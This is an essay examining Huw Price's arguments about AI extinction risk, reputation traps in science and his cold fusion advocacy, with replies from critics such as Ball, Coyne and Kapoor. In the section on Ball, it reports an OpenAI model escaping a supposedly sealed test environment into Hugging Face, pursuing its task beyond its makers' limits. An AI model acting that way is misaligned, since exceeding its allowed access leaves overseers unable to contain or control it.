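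That summer an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. Price and CSER's new director, Connelly, replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) that people can worry about both, especially as the two overlap. If addictive algorithms damage mental health, for instance, a society will find it harder to cope with any other threat. They also objected that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss a danger that some of the field's leading scientists took seriously. They said they were not taking a side on the danger itself. Price could consistently say this after signing the pause letter, since a person can want to slow AI development without thinking a catastrophe likely, but by then he was hardly neutral about what to do.

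Price then reworked the reply alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), whose title refers to his maxim that worse outcomes deserve attention at lower probabilities. He discussed two objections. The first was that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI disaster. Price answered that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, was that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block anything by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Price agreed that this was reasonable in general but thought it irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities were "very far from tiny".

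These answers fit together badly. The claimed probabilities answer the Pascal's mugging objection only if they are meaningful, and the first objection was that they may not be. Price relied on expertise here, which is exactly what critics dispute. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic only by induction, by deduction or with a subjective estimate, and that governments need better justification than the published figures offer before they adopt costly policies, such as restricting the open release of AI models, which would hurt some companies and users much more than others. This is a real problem for the pause that Price signed up to, because those a pause would hurt could ask for more than an expert's guess, but it does not weaken his case for studying the risk or taking it seriously.

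The final version, Price's *Big bang, low bar*, appeared in Royal Society Open Science in May 2024. Price seems to have published nothing further on AI in 2025 or 2026.

### The argument in 2026

The objection from AI's poor record is weaker now than it was in 2013, when Price had to argue that machines might one day do work such as mathematical research at all. In summer 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reported that Tsimerman was leaving because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone and because he no longer saw much future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing.

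Even so, machines have not overtaken people at everything. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, and they expect this to continue. But when they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. An intelligence explosion requires machines to do this kind of research well. Humans are also still clearly ahead by the standard Price chose in 2013, control over the environment.

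Kapoor and colleagues also think that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than what AI can do. Self-driving cars are a good example. In 2012, Price and Tallinn suggested that robot drivers might completely rewire economies "in the next decade or so". Fourteen years later, Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers but still facing resistance.

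Price could reply that his argument never depended on speed, and that a fifty-year transition can still end badly. He could add that institutions hold machines back only as long as people run those institutions, and that the commercial pressure he described in 2016 gives companies a reason to hand more of the work to machines. But if Kapoor and colleagues are right, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, which undermines his claim that humanity must get everything right the first time. They prefer to defend against AI's risks by making society more resilient, with alignment as only one part of that effort, and Price's essays offer no argument against this approach.

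The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else, partly by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions are too powerful for others to understand. He says journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best. A few weeks earlier, he had complained that nobody asked Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, how he arrived at his estimate of a more than 10% risk of human extinction within a decade.

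Ball's criticism applies more strongly to Price's later work than to his earlier work. In 2023 Price told readers to listen to the experts, and he based much of his case against *Nature* on their standing. His 2013 argument does not rely on insiders, because anyone can judge whether human intelligence is contingent and whether machines might surpass it, and the answers do not depend on who profits from the story.

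Ball also thinks that talk of doom shifts responsibility from companies to machines. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and got into the data platform Hugging Face. News reports said the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. Ball added that the engineers could have stopped the model at any time if they had been paying attention.

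But Price had worried about inattentive humans from the start. In 2013 he wrote that humanity's fate was in the hands of "a very large and poorly organized committee", shortsighted if not actually reckless. The OpenAI case fits that description quite well. A program that was not hostile pursued its task beyond the limits its makers intended, and people failed to notice. The case is poor evidence that AI will cause human extinction, but it does not show that the makers of more capable systems will pay more attention.

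Gowers, who is also a Fields medallist, used to worry more about climate change than about AI. He has joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute for AI safety, and he supports it with a calculation that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is correct, but nobody knows whether mathematicians could achieve the 0.1%. His better reason is that he does not know how worried he ought to be and, with so much at stake, would like as many people as possible to think seriously about it. Price gave much the same reason for founding CSER.

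## Does science dismiss unlikely dangers too quickly?

Price thinks it does, and he hoped CSER would help. The founders wanted the centre to act as what he called a "reputational counterweight", lending Cambridge's name to subjects that seemed "a bit flakey". They wanted these subjects to look respectable enough for competent people to work out which risks mattered and which they could safely ignore, but did not mean to vouch for every alarming idea.

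The Templeton grant funded five subprojects, including one on this problem called "Extreme risk and the culture of science". In their application, the Cambridge team wrote that anyone trying to foresee extreme risks may have to consider far-fetched possibilities, and that scientists are bad at this because they are under pressure to work within accepted theories. The team admitted that most fringe ideas turn out to be wrong and that science usually finds the good ones in the end, but they worried about the delay. The biologist Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize after her colleagues had ignored her for decades, but a catastrophe might happen before scientists took a warning about it seriously.

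CSER and a Dublin project called When Experts Disagree held a workshop on the same theme at Trinity College in April 2017. The organisers invited philosophers of science and people they called mavericks, who described how other scientists had treated their work on AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. The organisers asked whether science needed a "Maverick Room" to protect its useful outsiders. So CSER still saw AI risk as a subject that could damage a scientist's reputation.

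### How a reputation trap works

Price uses the term "reputation trap" for a subject so discredited that scientists who take it seriously risk their own standing. For example, some early experiments might fail, leading most scientists to conclude that the subject is nonsense. When somebody later reports a positive result, journals decline to review it and colleagues don't read it, because they have already dismissed the subject. The lack of respectable evidence then seems to confirm the original conclusion. Price added that the trap is also hard to criticize, since anyone who asks whether scientists have been too dismissive starts to look like a crank too.

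Price did not want to abolish such barriers, which save scientists from wasting time and usually do little harm when they lead to a mistake. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, for example, met ridicule for their idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and the result was presumably some years of worse ulcer treatment. Price's objection applies to cases where a false negative, meaning the dismissal of a correct claim or warning, would do great harm.

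Here he relied on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who spoke at the 2017 workshop. Douglas argues that people's tolerance for each kind of error should depend on what is at stake. Emergency doctors test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than running unneeded tests. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Douglas thinks scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider what happens if they are wrong. Price named this the Douglas Doctrine and suggested the slogan "High stakes/low bar", which he later changed to "Big bang, low bar".

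An invented example shows how an unlikely danger can still be worth investigating. Suppose an inquiry costs £1 million and could avert a loss of £10 billion. If *p* is the chance that the warning is right and that the inquiry averts the loss, the inquiry more than pays for itself on average when *p* is above 1 in 10,000, because *p* × £10 billion is then more than £1 million. If the warning has a 1% chance of being right, and the inquiry would avert the loss in only 1% of those cases, *p* is exactly 1 in 10,000 and the inquiry breaks even on average.

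Probabilities this small are hard to estimate. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that a risk estimate should account for how reliable the underlying theory, model and calculation are. If an expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, the possible mistake is the bigger worry. This supports Price against people who are certain that a danger is negligible, though a bad argument that something is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous.

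### Cold fusion as Price's test

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed a current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, and measured more heat than they thought any chemical process could explain. Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the result, and within months most physicists had dismissed the claim. In 2000 Time magazine listed cold fusion among the worst ideas of the century, and Scientific American's *Genie in a Bottle* described that judgment as sensible.

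Price became interested in this question in 2011, the year he met Tallinn, because a physicist friend joked on Facebook about how many laws of physics were being broken in Italy. An Italian laboratory had reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, and an engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor, the E-Cat. They bet a dinner on which claim was less unlikely. The friend chose the neutrinos because respectable scientists had reported them. Price chose Rossi's claim because faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn relativity, while cold fusion needed only a new way to release energy that everyone agrees is there. The neutrino result turned out to come from a loose fibre-optic cable.

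Aeon published Price's essay on the subject in December 2015 as "The Cold Fusion Horizon", although he preferred his own title, *My Dinner with Andrea* (2015). By then he was hopeful. Swedish and Italian physicists had tested Rossi's device twice and reported heat they could not explain, and a one-megawatt version was being tested in Florida, funded by the industrialist Tom Darden. Price accepted that fraud or a large measurement error was still possible, but thought both were increasingly unlikely. He suspected that the field was already advancing quickly and would soon be mainstream.

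The Florida trial ended in 2016 with a very favourable report from the expert appointed to validate it. Darden's company, Industrial Heat, was not convinced and refused to pay the $89 million fee that Rossi said it owed him. Rossi sued, then dropped the case in a 2017 settlement. That November Price met him at a demonstration in Stockholm and was unimpressed. By 2019 Price saw evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with Industrial Heat, though he still thought there was some reason to believe Rossi might have something.

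Price had also made bets with several critics at long odds. He would win if, within three years, either Rossi or the Californian company Brillouin Energy produced evidence making it more likely than not that their device worked. In March 2019 he conceded on Rossi but thought that Brillouin had very probably succeeded. That summer three judges, all physicists, ruled against him on both, although they were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field deserved serious attention. Price had been far too confident that the devices worked, and the bets are a better test of his judgement than his essays because both sides had agreed the terms in advance.

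In 2022 Price admitted that progress had been slower than he had suggested, calling it "more of a stroll than a gallop". He still expected the field to become mainstream. He also put the probability at 80% or more that a Japanese company, Clean Planet, had devices producing large amounts of unexplained heat.

### Cold fusion in 2025 and 2026

Cold fusion researchers have had more success in raising money than in convincing other scientists. Google spent about $10 million on a search for cold fusion, which it made public in 2019. According to the University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit the Cold Case of Cold Fusion*, the team of about 30 found no evidence of it but learned useful things about how metals and hydrogen interact. The European Union awarded two grants totalling almost €10 million for 2020 to 2024. In February 2023 ARPA-E, the American government's agency for risky energy research,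 announced $10 million for eight projects, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). In the U.S. Department of Energy announcement, the agency's director said the teams would try to find out whether the field showed promise or to show conclusively that it did not. ARPA-E (2025) lists $1.15 million for Texas Tech University, partly to help the other teams detect nuclear products.

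Price returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), which pointed to a 2025 paper in *Physical Review X* reporting signs of a new kind of fusion reaction at very low energy, and to encouraging early results from the ARPA-E programme. But it still described a reference experiment, one that different laboratories could repeat and that would convince outsiders, as something the field might achieve. No one had released a working reactor either. In 2021 the Japanese business press had reported that Clean Planet and a boiler manufacturer would have a commercial product in 2023. Clean Planet did win a grant of 1 billion yen from Tokyo's government in 2025, but the missed 2023 date should lower anyone's confidence in the 80%.

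The three say they are not neutral. Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler belong to a team in the ARPA-E programme and have received money from the Anthropocene Institute, whose president has invested in Brillouin. They are nearly certain that cold fusion's critics in 1989 were reckless, given what was at stake, and think it highly probable that those critics dismissed some interesting science. They are less sure that the world lost an important technology. The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on whether cold fusion is real, just as a reckless driver is at fault even if nobody gets hurt.

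The research continues. The French society SFSNMC's book of abstracts, *17th International Workshop on Anomalies in Hydrogen Loaded Metals* (2026), is from a meeting in Bergamo that March.

### What the critics said

The biologist Jerry Coyne replied to the Aeon essay in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015). He thought scientists had rejected cold fusion for good reasons. They had rushed to repeat the experiment and failed, and nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. He also saw an "anti-reputation trap", because the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. On Rossi, he cited the physicist Ethan Siegel, who had pointed out that Rossi himself helped to load the fuel and remove the powder in a supposedly independent test. Coyne suspected a hoax, and he was a better judge of Rossi than Price was.

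His argument about the Nobel Prize is less convincing. A scientist wins the prize only by succeeding but may suffer just for trying. Somebody who sees a 5% chance of success and a near certainty of ridicule could sensibly avoid the research, even if it would be worthwhile for the world. A US Navy scientist whose laboratory reopened the question recalled that people who had tried it before considered it "a career ender".

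The failed experiments are also weaker evidence than they look. Messinger and colleagues point out that Fleischmann and Pons had published too little detail for anyone to copy their experiment exactly. The pair reportedly found extra heat in only 10–20% of their electrodes, yet a famous attempt at MIT tested just one. Even if the effect were real, that attempt would have had at least an 80% chance of finding nothing. But this reasoning can excuse any number of failures. The US government's panel wrote in 1989 that people could discount any good negative experiment as "merely not working for unknown reasons". An effect that comes and goes unpredictably is hard to disprove, but an undetected measurement error might also come and go unpredictably.

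The hardest problem for Price is that many strange claims compete for attention. Coyne wrote that for every ignored Galileo there are a "gazillion" cranks, and one of his readers added that funding agencies always have more proposals than money. If 10,000 warnings like the one in the invented example each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, investigating them all would cost £10 billion and avert, on average, one loss of £10 billion. An agency that can afford ten inquiries has to rank the warnings, and "High stakes/low bar" only determines which warnings to consider.

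Price answered by setting a much higher bar for cold fusion, at 5%, and asking what well-informed people thought. His best evidence is a 2004 review by the US Department of Energy, in which a third of the 18 reviewers, who were experts from outside the field, found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing. The hundreds of papers by cold fusion researchers count for less, because scientists who find nothing are more likely to leave the field.

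### Price's four recommendations

Price's 2024 book chapter "Risk and Scientific Reputation" makes four recommendations for any field where wrongly dismissing a claim could be dangerous. Price wants scientists and journals to know Douglas's principle as well as they know that correlation is not causation. He wants them to understand reputation traps, so that they are more suspicious of their own scorn. He would discourage "epistemic slurs" such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which express contempt as well as disagreement. He also asks for epistemic humility, by which he means admitting that one's firmest beliefs may be wrong and listening to people who know the evidence better.

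This is sensible advice, but Price doesn't always follow it. He told Aeon's readers that if they thought him flaky without having studied the evidence, their reaction was a symptom of the trap, and he has repeatedly called the attitude behind it a pathology. This is close to calling people cranks, and it is unfair to busy readers, who cannot study the evidence for every odd claim and have to rely on reputation for most of them.

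### Are warnings about AI a similar case?

In 2015 Price wrote that a false positive on cold fusion would waste only a little time and money. Research into an AI risk that proved unfounded would also waste little, but a long halt to AI development could delay new medicines or cleaner energy. Price's own principle covers such losses. In 2019 he wrote that for hungry sailors, missing an island can be as deadly as hitting an iceberg. Avoiding disaster and gaining benefits were both reasons to do more research on cold fusion, but fear of disaster from AI might keep people from its benefits.

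In "Big bang, low bar", Price came closest to saying how much risk from AI would be acceptable. He compared AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price wanted a much lower risk for AI and suggested, as a very crude upper limit, the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights.

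Airlines know their accident rate because planes make about 100,000 flights a day. Nobody has such a record for human extinction, so no AI company could show that its risk was below 1 in 10 million. If governments required such proof before anyone could build advanced AI, they would in effect be banning it. Price used the figure only to argue that people who want to set the danger aside need a much stronger case than people who want to discuss it.

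AI risk is no longer in a reputation trap, although many people still scoff at it. By 2023 politicians were discussing it in the White House and Downing Street, and Price and Connelly could write that the scientists raising the alarm were "not fringe figures". *Nature* still called such warnings fearmongering, and the *Washington Post* quoted critics who compared them to a religion. By 2026 the subject had the public support of two Fields medallists, Tsimerman and Gowers. Ball, who wrote *Nature*'s sceptical commentary on cold fusion in 2019, now finds journalists too credulous about AI doom, a complaint nobody could make about cold fusion. The most likely reason for the difference is that millions of people have watched AI improve, while cold fusion's supporters still have no device that works in front of sceptics.
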